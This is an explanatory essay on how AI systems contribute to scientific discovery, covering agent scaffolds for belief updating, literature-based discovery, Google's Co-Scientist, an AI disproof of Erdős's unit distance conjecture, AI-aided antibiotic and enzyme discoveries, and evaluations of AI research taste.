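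Even between these two, some effects are much larger than the average. On a task that involved placing a molecule on a crystal surface, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded every time with structured tool calls and never with ReAct. Formatting errors are a likely reason, since 41% of its traces contained malformed responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time with both.

A separate experiment supports the researchers' conclusion better. They started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. In the procedural task, one or two steps raised the success rate. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, or plan a chemical synthesis, they improved only when given nearly the whole solution. A good start evidently doesn't correct the later reasoning, but a scaffold could also intervene each time a result arrives.

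### Making agents record their beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that does this, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a permanent register, along with the probability it assigns to the hypothesis being true. It can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.

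The researchers tested the protocol on questions about crystals. In each task, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to find out which structure a simulation program favoured for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. In one run, a textbook explanation based on the atoms' electrons started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 after tests. The agent proposed a revised version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and then looked for a different explanation. The register records this refutation-driven revision, so anyone can follow it.

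Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs of this agent with three runs of a planning agent that had the same base model and simulation tools. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The agent with the protocol usually followed new evidence with a belief update. This difference is partly built in, because only the protocol requires an agent to record its beliefs. The comparison didn't measure which agent's conclusions were more accurate.

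These results show that a scaffold can change an agent's procedure, but an agent can follow a procedure and still reason badly. They are therefore consistent with the claim that scaffolds can't repair the fault. The model estimates the probabilities itself instead of calculating them with a formula, and the agent decides whether its own evidence is trustworthy. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have been confident only when that was justified, or may not have tested its preferred hypotheses hard enough.

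The protocol also worked less well with weaker base models. On one task, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, and GPT-4.1 proposed four. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of them, so it ignored its evidence despite the protocol. Takahara and Mizoguchi regard the scaffold and the base model as complementary.

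Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy, and their paper, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, provides better evidence against the strong claim. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, checks every hypothesis against all the results so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The base model then updates its confidence in each hypothesis. When it needs a new hypothesis, it drafts four and picks the most promising. It must review the whole record once before it can submit an answer.

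Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with ReAct, one of the two scaffolds in the trace study, and gave both the same number of experiments. One test was NewtonBench, the benchmark of altered physical laws. In the other, agents had to find the formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction.

| Base model | Altered laws: ReAct | Altered laws: EpiCompass | Enzymes: ReAct | Enzymes: EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
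| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 85.2% |

Accuracy rose by 2 to 16 points in all six comparisons, so the choice of scaffold can matter a good deal. But even when they all used EpiCompass, the base models still differed by up to 19 points on the altered laws.

The gains came partly from reducing the fault that the trace study describes. On the altered laws, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief in 9.5% of runs, down from 15.7%. It made claims that its own data didn't support in 19.8% of runs, down from 25.1%.

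Belief updates explained only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed them and kept the rest of the scaffold, accuracy fell by 11 points on the enzyme task but by only 3 on the altered laws. Most of the improvement in physics came from drafting several hypotheses and reviewing the record before answering.

The written explanations improved much less than the predictions. On DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated worlds with strange physics, EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth of what it was with ReAct, but the model's explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51 out of 1. The other two models' explanations improved slightly.

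*EvoSCM* (2026) describes a related scaffold that stores an agent's beliefs as causal models it can run, so that experiments can contradict specific predictions. None of these three projects repeated the test with reversed evidence. A belief record might help an agent notice that PAX7 now fits the tendon data better than PECAM1. But an agent that started 99% sure of PECAM1 could record the conflict, lower its confidence slightly and still give the same answer.

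## Can machines connect findings from separate fields?

The agents in those experiments had access to all the results they needed. Integration is harder when half of an idea is in one field's journals and half in another's, because few specialists read both. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found such a case in medicine.

About 2,000 articles dealt with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. They linked the disease to thick blood, overreactive blood vessels, and platelets (the cells that start clots) that clump too easily. About 1,000 other articles linked fish oil in the diet to improvements in the same three things. The two groups of researchers had hardly noticed each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

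As Swanson later reported, a team at Albany Medical College tested the idea in a controlled trial of 32 patients. The team concluded in 1988 that the supplements may help patients tolerate cold. The trial was small, but it gave his hypothesis some independent support.

### Why the method finds too much

Researchers call this approach literature-based discovery. One set of articles links A (fish oil) to B (blood thickness), another links B to C (Raynaud's disease), and no article links A to C. A program can search for such gaps by listing the terms that appear in articles about C, then the terms that appear alongside each of those.

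But there are far too many gaps. If the articles on a disease mention 100 possible Bs, and each B also appears in articles about 300 substances, there are 30,000 chains. Many go through a B too vague to mean anything, such as "blood". Others lead to a substance with the opposite of the desired effect. For example, a food that thickens the blood may appear with the term "blood thickness" as often as a food that thins it, but it would probably make Raynaud's worse.

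Swanson did the filtering himself. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) call his techniques "manually intensive" and describe a partly automatic way to recover the same links. Their method extracts whole assertions from articles, such as "fish oil reduces platelet clumping", instead of only terms that appear together, which helps identify the direction of an effect. But they were looking for a discovery they already knew about, which is much easier than spotting a new one among thousands of chains.

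### Goertzel's logic engine

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his company Osiris wanted software to do more of the reasoning. Osiris' *Integrative Genomics as a Case Study for Integrative AI* describes a hybrid system with a pattern finder and a separate logic engine:

1. A program called MOSES searches genetic data for patterns, such as combinations of genes that are common in people who live exceptionally long. It writes each pattern as a small program.
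2. The system stores these programs in AtomSpace, a network that can also hold other kinds of knowledge.
3. It adds facts from biological ontologies, which are organised descriptions of what genes do, and statements that IBM's Watson software has extracted from biological texts.
4. The logic engine, PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks), combines the patterns with this knowledge to propose how the genes affect ageing.

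PLN attaches probabilities to its statements, so it can estimate the probability of a conclusion drawn from a chain like Swanson's. Suppose 80% of the genes in MOSES's patterns help repair DNA, and 30% of all DNA-repair genes affect ageing, compared with 5% of other genes. PLN's rule for such chains gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, so a gene from the patterns has a 25% chance of affecting ageing.

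The rule assumes that the repair genes in the patterns are typical of repair genes in general. If the ones in the patterns happened to have no effect on ageing, the right answer would be 1%. The engine can rank chains by probability, which Swanson's method couldn't, but the ranking's accuracy depends on this assumption.

Osiris announced that it would publish a series of papers in 2019 on new discoveries about ageing and disease. The announcement doesn't name any of the genes, give an accuracy rate or describe an experiment that tested one of the system's conclusions. It is evidence that the group had a plausible design for integration, but not that the design worked. Osiris also planned to adapt the method to finance, which would have tested whether it could transfer to another field.

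### Co-Scientist's tournament of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist uses language models to propose connections and to filter them. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which accompanied the paper in *Nature*, describes a team of agents, all running on Gemini. A scientist supplies a research goal, and a supervisor agent divides it into tasks. One agent proposes hypotheses based on published papers and data. Another groups similar hypotheses so that the system explores a wide range, and a third reviews each one for correctness, quality and novelty.

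The hypotheses then compete in a tournament. A ranking agent compares two at a time, sometimes by staging a debate, and updates their scores using the Elo system from chess. In a common version of Elo, a winner takes 16 points from an equally rated opponent and about 24 from one rated 200 points higher. Another agent refines and combines the leading ideas and enters the new versions in the tournament. A final agent looks for lessons in the debates and writes the research proposal.

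Most of the computation goes into checking claims against the literature and databases. This should remove many of the bad chains that Swanson had to discard by hand. But the tournament judge is also a language model, so a high score means that Gemini ranked the idea above its rivals. The checks can catch a hypothesis that contradicts published results, but they can't show whether an untested one is true.

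Zhang's article in *Science and Technology Daily* describes one of Co-Scientist's less obvious proposals. A company was trying to dissolve droplets of protein and other molecules inside cells. Co-Scientist suggested gluing the droplets together instead, using click chemistry, a set of reactions that reliably join molecules. This might stop cells from reading MYC, a gene involved in many cancers. The researchers found the idea attractive, and their laboratory had never considered it.

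### The Imperial College test

José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave Co-Scientist a question they had already answered in unpublished work. It concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA can make their own heads but not tails. They asked how these stretches of DNA had nevertheless spread to many species.

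After years of work, his team had found that the heads leave the cell without tails and pick up loose ones from different phages outside. The tail determines which species a head can enter. The team had kept this secret while it applied for a patent. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Co-Scientist received only the research question and the introduction and reference list from the team's paper. About two days later, one of its top hypotheses was that the heads could bind to tails from different phages.

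Costa had first tried Co-Scientist on an open question from his own field, conjugation, in which bacteria pass DNA directly to one another. The system returned five hypotheses, but he realised that testing even the best one would take many months. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) likewise explain that they tested the system on a solved problem because confirming a new hypothesis can take decades.

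Penadés described the result in detail in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* Co-Scientist had also suggested examining two proteins that the team already knew were important for attaching a tail. Other AI systems, given the same material, hadn't found the answer. But Co-Scientist's answer left out how or where the heads met the tails, and Penadés said "the reply was crap" when the team pressed it for this detail.

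He also said that all the facts needed for the answer were already known. Phage biologists had known for decades that the tail determines the host, and that heads from one culture can join tails from another in a test tube. His team had missed the answer because it assumed that the particles leaving a cell were complete.

The main objection is that an earlier paper had come even closer. In 2023 the team reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, and Co-Scientist had access to that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the tails had to come from a phage infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist's answer may have come from reconsidering that restriction or just from leaving it out, and the test can't show which.

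The result is still good, since the experts had the same papers and took years. But it is one question, and both halves of the answer came from phage biology, so it is little evidence of whether Co-Scientist can join separate fields. Co-Scientist came closer to doing so with another hypothesis, that the same pieces of DNA might also spread by conjugation. Penadés had never considered this because he had always thought of them as travelling by phage. His team had started to test it when he gave the interview.

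According to Zhang, Costa compared discovery to a 100-metre race in which an AI assistant lets scientists start from the 30-metre mark. Maria Liakata, a language-processing researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the system needed so many resources that other scientists couldn't readily repeat the study without Google. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it would begin giving individual researchers access.

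### Patel's question

Early in 2025, many people thought that language models should have made more connections of this kind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked a guest why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice when two facts about a symptom added up to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, repeats the question and reports that Patel had received no good answers. Cowen recalled replying in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them," but he was less sure by 2025.

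Later that year, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that models, unlike people, don't keep learning after training or think in the background, as people do when an idea comes to them in the shower. He proposed a "daydreaming" loop to add both abilities. A program would keep drawing pairs of concepts from the model's memory, one model would look for links between them, and a second would discard the bad links. The good links would go back into memory, where they could lead to others.

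Branwen expected this to be expensive because so few pairs would be worth keeping. With 100,000 concepts there are about five billion pairs. Suppose one pair in ten million leads to something valuable, so that 500 pairs are good. If the second model keeps all 500 but accepts one bad pair in a thousand, it will pass about five million bad pairs, or 10,000 for every good one. The loop would have Swanson's problem on a much larger scale, and its success would depend mainly on the second model.

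One reader replied to Gwern's essay that models had probably had some insights already. The reader thought a better question was whether any system could produce and recognise real scientific insights as often as human scientists do, and agreed that none had yet.

### A geometry problem and its number theory

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture in geometry using tools from algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factorise in systems larger than the ordinary integers.

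The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair includes two points.

Erdős did better by choosing a different distance as the unit. On a large grid, most points have 8 others at distance √5, each one step away in one direction and two in the other. They have 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance equals 1 puts every pair of points that were that far apart at unit distance.

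The number doubles each time because 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Each of these primes splits into two factors in a number system that includes i, the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor or the other leads to different points at the same distance, so every extra prime of this kind doubles the choices. But the primes get larger, and the grid needs many more points to fit the longer distances, so the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

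Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked and explained the disproof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They describe how it reverses Erdős's approach. Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems, which include further irrational numbers such as √5 and √13. In a suitable system, a single prime such as 101 splits into a great many factors, which gives many choices without larger primes.

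The numbers in such a system form a grid with many dimensions, and the proof projects part of this grid onto a plane, like a shadow. Projection usually changes lengths, but the important steps have length 1 in each of the planes that make up the larger space, so they have length 1 in the projection.

The points usually spread out as a number system grows, which could cancel the gain. But number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build an endless series of systems, called an infinite class field tower, that limits this spread.

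An example with invented numbers shows why this is enough. Suppose each enlargement multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and each point's number of partners by 1.1. After f enlargements, there are n = 1,000^f points with about 1.1^f partners each. Since 1.1 is about 1,000^0.014, each point has about n^0.014 partners, and the number of pairs grows like n^1.014. The exponent stays at 1.014 as n grows, whereas with Erdős's grid it falls towards 1.

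Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, obtained that same exponent by improving the proof. The Decoder describes the gain as roughly 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points. The result disproves the conjecture but doesn't give the best possible arrangement. The true exponent could still be as high as 4/3, a limit that hasn't been lowered since 1984.

### Was the connection new?

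Mathematicians had connected the two fields before. Erdős's grid already used number theory, and others had applied class field towers to error-correcting codes and to packing spheres in many dimensions. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to disprove the conjecture with number systems of limited size. He writes in the companion paper that he considered letting them grow but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to follow and often fail.

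The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane. Sawin explains that this was easy to miss because fixing any one system and adding more primes, as Erdős did, gives essentially the same result he got. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a larger system would help.

Bloom says that finding the proof would have required a person to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough about class field towers. Few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts behind the companion paper could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one, but they had no particular reason to meet and look for it. Swanson's explanation for the fish-oil hypothesis is similar.

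So language models can now make a connection between fields that leads to a discovery, and Patel's observation no longer holds. The model was general-purpose and had no special scaffold for searching through proofs, which also counts against the idea that a daydreaming loop is necessary. But the model made the connection after someone gave it the problem. The result therefore fits Cowen's old reply better, and it doesn't test ideas that arise without a question, which were Branwen's main concern.

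Arul Shankar reports in the companion paper that the model tried ideas from a wide range of mathematics, mostly to build a counterexample, and worked quite methodically once it reached the crucial idea. This resembles a daydreaming loop aimed at a single problem. However, Smithsonian Magazine notes that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the reasoning and not the original output, so outsiders can't follow the whole search.

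### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős's problems and ran the model on it. The model produced the proof in one attempt, without anyone supplying the mathematical idea. People then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the presentation.

The nine mathematicians made the proof shorter and more general. The original used many primes at once, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The short version in the companion paper proves an exponent about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which still disproves the conjecture. Sawin's separate work raised that margin to 0.014. The group also identified closely related work that the AI's paper had not cited properly.

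According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues then used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Bloom had already thought a good deal about the conjecture, and said people try harder once they know something might be possible.

Timothy Gowers, a 1998 Fields medallist, was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things, but thought a proof would need a major new idea. In the companion paper he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. For this disproof, the first two hints might be "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction", and he thinks the full list would be fairly short. But he also expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be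 hard to explain away like this.

The success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Daniel Litt says that the best results from AI working alone have come from running models through whole lists of problems. Wood adds that the published proof leaves out all the times an AI has wrongly claimed to have one.

### Why a proof is easier to confirm

OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He needed no new measurements, because a proof contains everything required to judge it. Victor Wang notes that the simplified argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. A computer can check every step of a long proof once a person or a program has translated the argument into a formal language.

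Biological links also don't combine the way links in a proof do. In a proof, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. But suppose fish oil thins the blood of half of Raynaud's patients, and thinner blood relieves symptoms in half. If these are different halves, fish oil helps nobody, even though both findings are true. Only a trial on patients can show whether fish oil helps.

Producing too many candidates is much less of a problem when they can be checked reliably. A mathematical system can try thousands of connections and discard every one that doesn't lead to a valid proof. In biology, a critic such as Co-Scientist's ranking agent can reorder the list, but people still have to do experiments to find out which ideas are true. Costa expected to spend months on just one of his.

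Even in mathematics, somebody has to check AI's results. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians aren't prepared enough for this. Checking the proof formally by computer avoids that problem, provided the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

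## What do people still do in research led by AI?

In the unit distance problem, people chose the question and checked the proof, and a model did most of the work in between. A discovery in biology takes at least four steps: choosing a question, noticing something in the data, explaining it, and testing the explanation in a laboratory. People and software divided these steps differently in the discoveries of two antibiotics, in 2020 and 2025, and of an enzyme system in 2026.

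### Two antibiotics

In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for antibiotics chemically unlike existing ones. They tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop the bacteria growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. The team tested the top 99 in the laboratory, and 51 of them stopped the bacteria growing. From those 51, they chose a molecule that looked little like any known antibiotic and had once been studied as a diabetes treatment. They named it halicin and used it to treat infections in mice.

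The network produced a score for each molecule but no explanation. The researchers found through further experiments that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes to make energy.

Catacutan, Stokes and colleagues instead used software to help explain how the drug enterololin works, as they reported in *Nature Microbiology* in 2025. They found the drug in the traditional way, by testing more than 10,000 compounds on bacteria. It stops the growth of *E. coli* and its relatives but spares most other gut bacteria, which might make it useful for people with inflammatory bowel disease. The software, DiffDock, is a narrow model that predicts how a small molecule will fit into a protein. It predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps maintain the bacterium's outer membrane.

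A molecule can fit a protein without affecting it, so the team also grew bacteria until some became resistant to the drug. Most of the resistant bacteria had mutations in the genes for LolCDE, which is good evidence that the prediction was right. The researchers used DiffDock to decide where to look among thousands of bacterial proteins, but they needed the experiment to test its prediction.

### An enzyme system found by Claude agents

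Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that make DNA copies of RNA. They help many bacteria fight off viruses, and laboratories use them to copy and edit genes. Biologists look for new ones in databases of DNA and protein sequences, which double in size every four years.

A standard search program, or pipeline, retrieves relatives of a known system and sorts them by features that someone chose in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that it can't flag an anomaly outside those features. If it records only the enzyme's length and the genes on either side, for example, it will miss an unusual stretch of DNA that contains no gene. SKICAT had a similar limit because it had to classify every object in the sky as a star, a fuzzy star, a galaxy or an artefact. Experts who look at the sequences themselves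 often catch what a pipeline misses, but they can't read billions of them.

The Anthropic team wanted to know whether a language model could do this reading. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. In one brief, the scientists asked for new reverse transcriptase systems from a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

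The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and scored 3,564 gene families that might be the enzymes' partners, but sent people only 19 reports.

The most interesting report came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual phage enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats.

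Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Together with the session record, this suggests that the agent detected the pattern in the sequence itself rather than only recalling a known system. That is encouraging after the tests in which agents ignored reversed evidence, although here the agent had no familiar answer that could conflict with the evidence.

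The array resembles CRISPR, in which repeats in bacterial DNA separate short sequences that guide an enzyme to matching DNA. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool. But ART has none of the genes that normally accompany a CRISPR array.

Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array accounted for up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. So the array is active, but the scientists hadn't shown that the enzyme was active or that it acted on the RNAs. To explain the system, they would still have to find out what the RNAs bind to and what the partner protein does.

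Anthropic announced the result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The 28 October revision still described the system's function as unknown.

| Step | Halicin | Enterololin | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People wrote the brief, and agents chose which leads to follow |
| Noticing | A neural network and people | People | An agent |
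| Explaining | People | A narrow model and people | Nobody yet |
| Testing | People | People | People, so far only in part |

The column for ART shows a change from 2020. The halicin network could only score molecules on a property that people had chosen, but nobody had told the Claude agents to look for repeats.

### The dispute over credit

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had found the pattern first. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described it in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's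 Claim* (2026) reports that the company denies this. Mestre still said he would stop using Claude.

Mestre could be right that his team came first even if the agents found the pattern independently. The agent checked its finding against the published literature, so it couldn't have found an unpublished thesis there. The session record shows how the agent came across the repeats in that phage. But to rule out that something in the model's training made it more likely to pursue them, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic trained it on.

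Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". One wrote, in a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* sees some value in narrowing down the candidates, but argues that AI companies are wrong to present their systems as discoverers because knowledge usually comes from many people and tools working together. By contrast, *Science and Technology Daily* reports that Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology.

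The history of CRISPR partly supports each side. Japanese researchers reported its strange repeats in 1987, and without such reports nobody would have had anything to explain. But no experiment showed that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. If ART follows the same course, the agents have done the equivalent of the 1987 report. In the old division of labour, they did the mining and, by comparing the pattern with known systems and papers, some of the integration, but the interpretation has yet to be done.

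### Choosing experiments when the score is known

A system that led research would also need judgement about what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this separately from coding skill. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal gives every participant the same eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, so it does not test the ability to pick problems.

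The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The model keeps proposing experiments this way until it has used 40 hours of computing time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

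They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 came out as 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, so it would have matched a 40-hour expert attempt in about 17 hours. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, because results varied a lot between problems. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

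This is strong evidence that a model can choose experiments better than good researchers when everyone knows what counts as success. Participants got a reliable score for each attempt, usually within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the problems without telling the models how they would be scored, and the efficiency of two earlier models fell by half or more. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. No human expert tried this harder version.

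The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. Training the same network twice gives slightly different scores. The strongest human participants measured this variation at the start and later ignored any improvement that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

To see how original the work was, the researchers had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known parts, and some altered a part, but none included a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered one. So these problems rewarded skilful use of existing methods, and we can't use them to judge whether models are worse than people at inventing new ones.

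### Inventing a method

Prime Intellect, an AI company, also saw no fundamentally new methods when it had several models work on an AI research problem. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they relied too heavily on other people's solutions, so it gave these models no internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but the winning ideas all resembled published ones.

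A model can beat the experts on TasteVal without inventing anything. Suppose careful use of known methods can raise a score from 60 to 70, and a new method raises it to 90. A model that reaches 70 in half an expert's time is twice as efficient as the expert by TasteVal's measure. If it then stops improving at 71, it has gained only one of the 20 points the new method adds, or 5%.

An OpenAI model found an original way to disprove the unit distance conjecture, so the lack of inventions doesn't show that models can't have new ideas. But a training method is harder to check than a proof. Testing it takes an experiment that someone has to pay for, and a good idea may look bad until the details are right.

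### Answering an open question

Deciding what would count as an answer to a research question is an even less defined job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

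They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents had also started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they ran into trouble when deciding whether those hypotheses were worth pursuing.

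One agent studied how to detect distribution shift with TabPFN, the foundation model for tables. It tried six measures based on the model's internal numbers, found that none helped, and concluded that such measures offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" because a seventh measure might have worked. The other agent, which studied the personas that language models adopt, had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

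The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the base model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised the same point as Nguyen about the six measures. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

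Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. But Kirgis and colleagues got similar failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The base model matters too. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was only 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, so Opus 5.5 might do better on these questions, but it would still have no score to measure whether an idea was working.

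Choosing the question seems to be harder still. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that picks its own question within an area that people set in a sentence or two. The system produced five finished papers without further research input from people. AI reviewers rated them about good enough for a specialist workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. No human reviewers checked those grades, but the paper itself concludes that forming questions that matter is the part that most needs work.

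According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimates that people now make a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. Even if this is accurate, it may not mean much, because some decisions matter more than others. In the enzyme search, agents made thousands of decisions and people wrote one brief, but a different brief would have led to a different search.

### A growing queue of untested ideas

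Faster work on one step can leave more to do at the next. The search that found ART took less than a day, but more than a month after the announcement, Anthropic still didn't know what the system does.

Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten ideas a month and can test five. If AI doubles the number of ideas and lets the laboratory test six, its backlog grows by 14 a month instead of five, even though it tests more ideas. Someone then has to decide which ideas to test.

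Experiments in biology are slow and expensive, and each usually answers only part of the question, so choosing the wrong one wastes time and money. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI should keep comparing hypotheses with new results while scientists choose which experiments to run.

### Work that people keep for other reasons

The rejected papers and missing inventions are evidence that current systems do some things badly. But people also do a lot of work that a system could do if it had the right tools, if the work were cheaper, or if people were willing to let it.

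Finding data is one example of the problem of access. In an article for Anthropic, the virus researcher Laura Luebbert describes 120 requests for genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a large public database. One request was for Ebola sequences from the early months of the 2014 outbreak in West Africa. The correct set had 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts. An analysis of one of these incomplete sets dated the outbreak's origin to 1922.

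The agents' average accuracy on the 120 requests ranged from 17% to 91%. Many of the database's filters work only through menus on its website, so an agent has to write a long program to reproduce them. When Luebbert and her colleagues gave the agents a tool that applied the filters correctly, every agent scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. The base models hadn't changed, so most of the failures came from how people had built the database. Even without the tool, newer models already did much better than older ones.

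Whether agents can do laboratory work also depends partly on their access to equipment. Yoon and colleagues mention agents that have planned and carried out chemical syntheses. Whether a laboratory connects its equipment to an agent depends largely on cost, and a routine measurement is much easier to automate than a newly devised experiment. People ran the experiments for ART, and nobody tested whether agents could have run them with suitable equipment.

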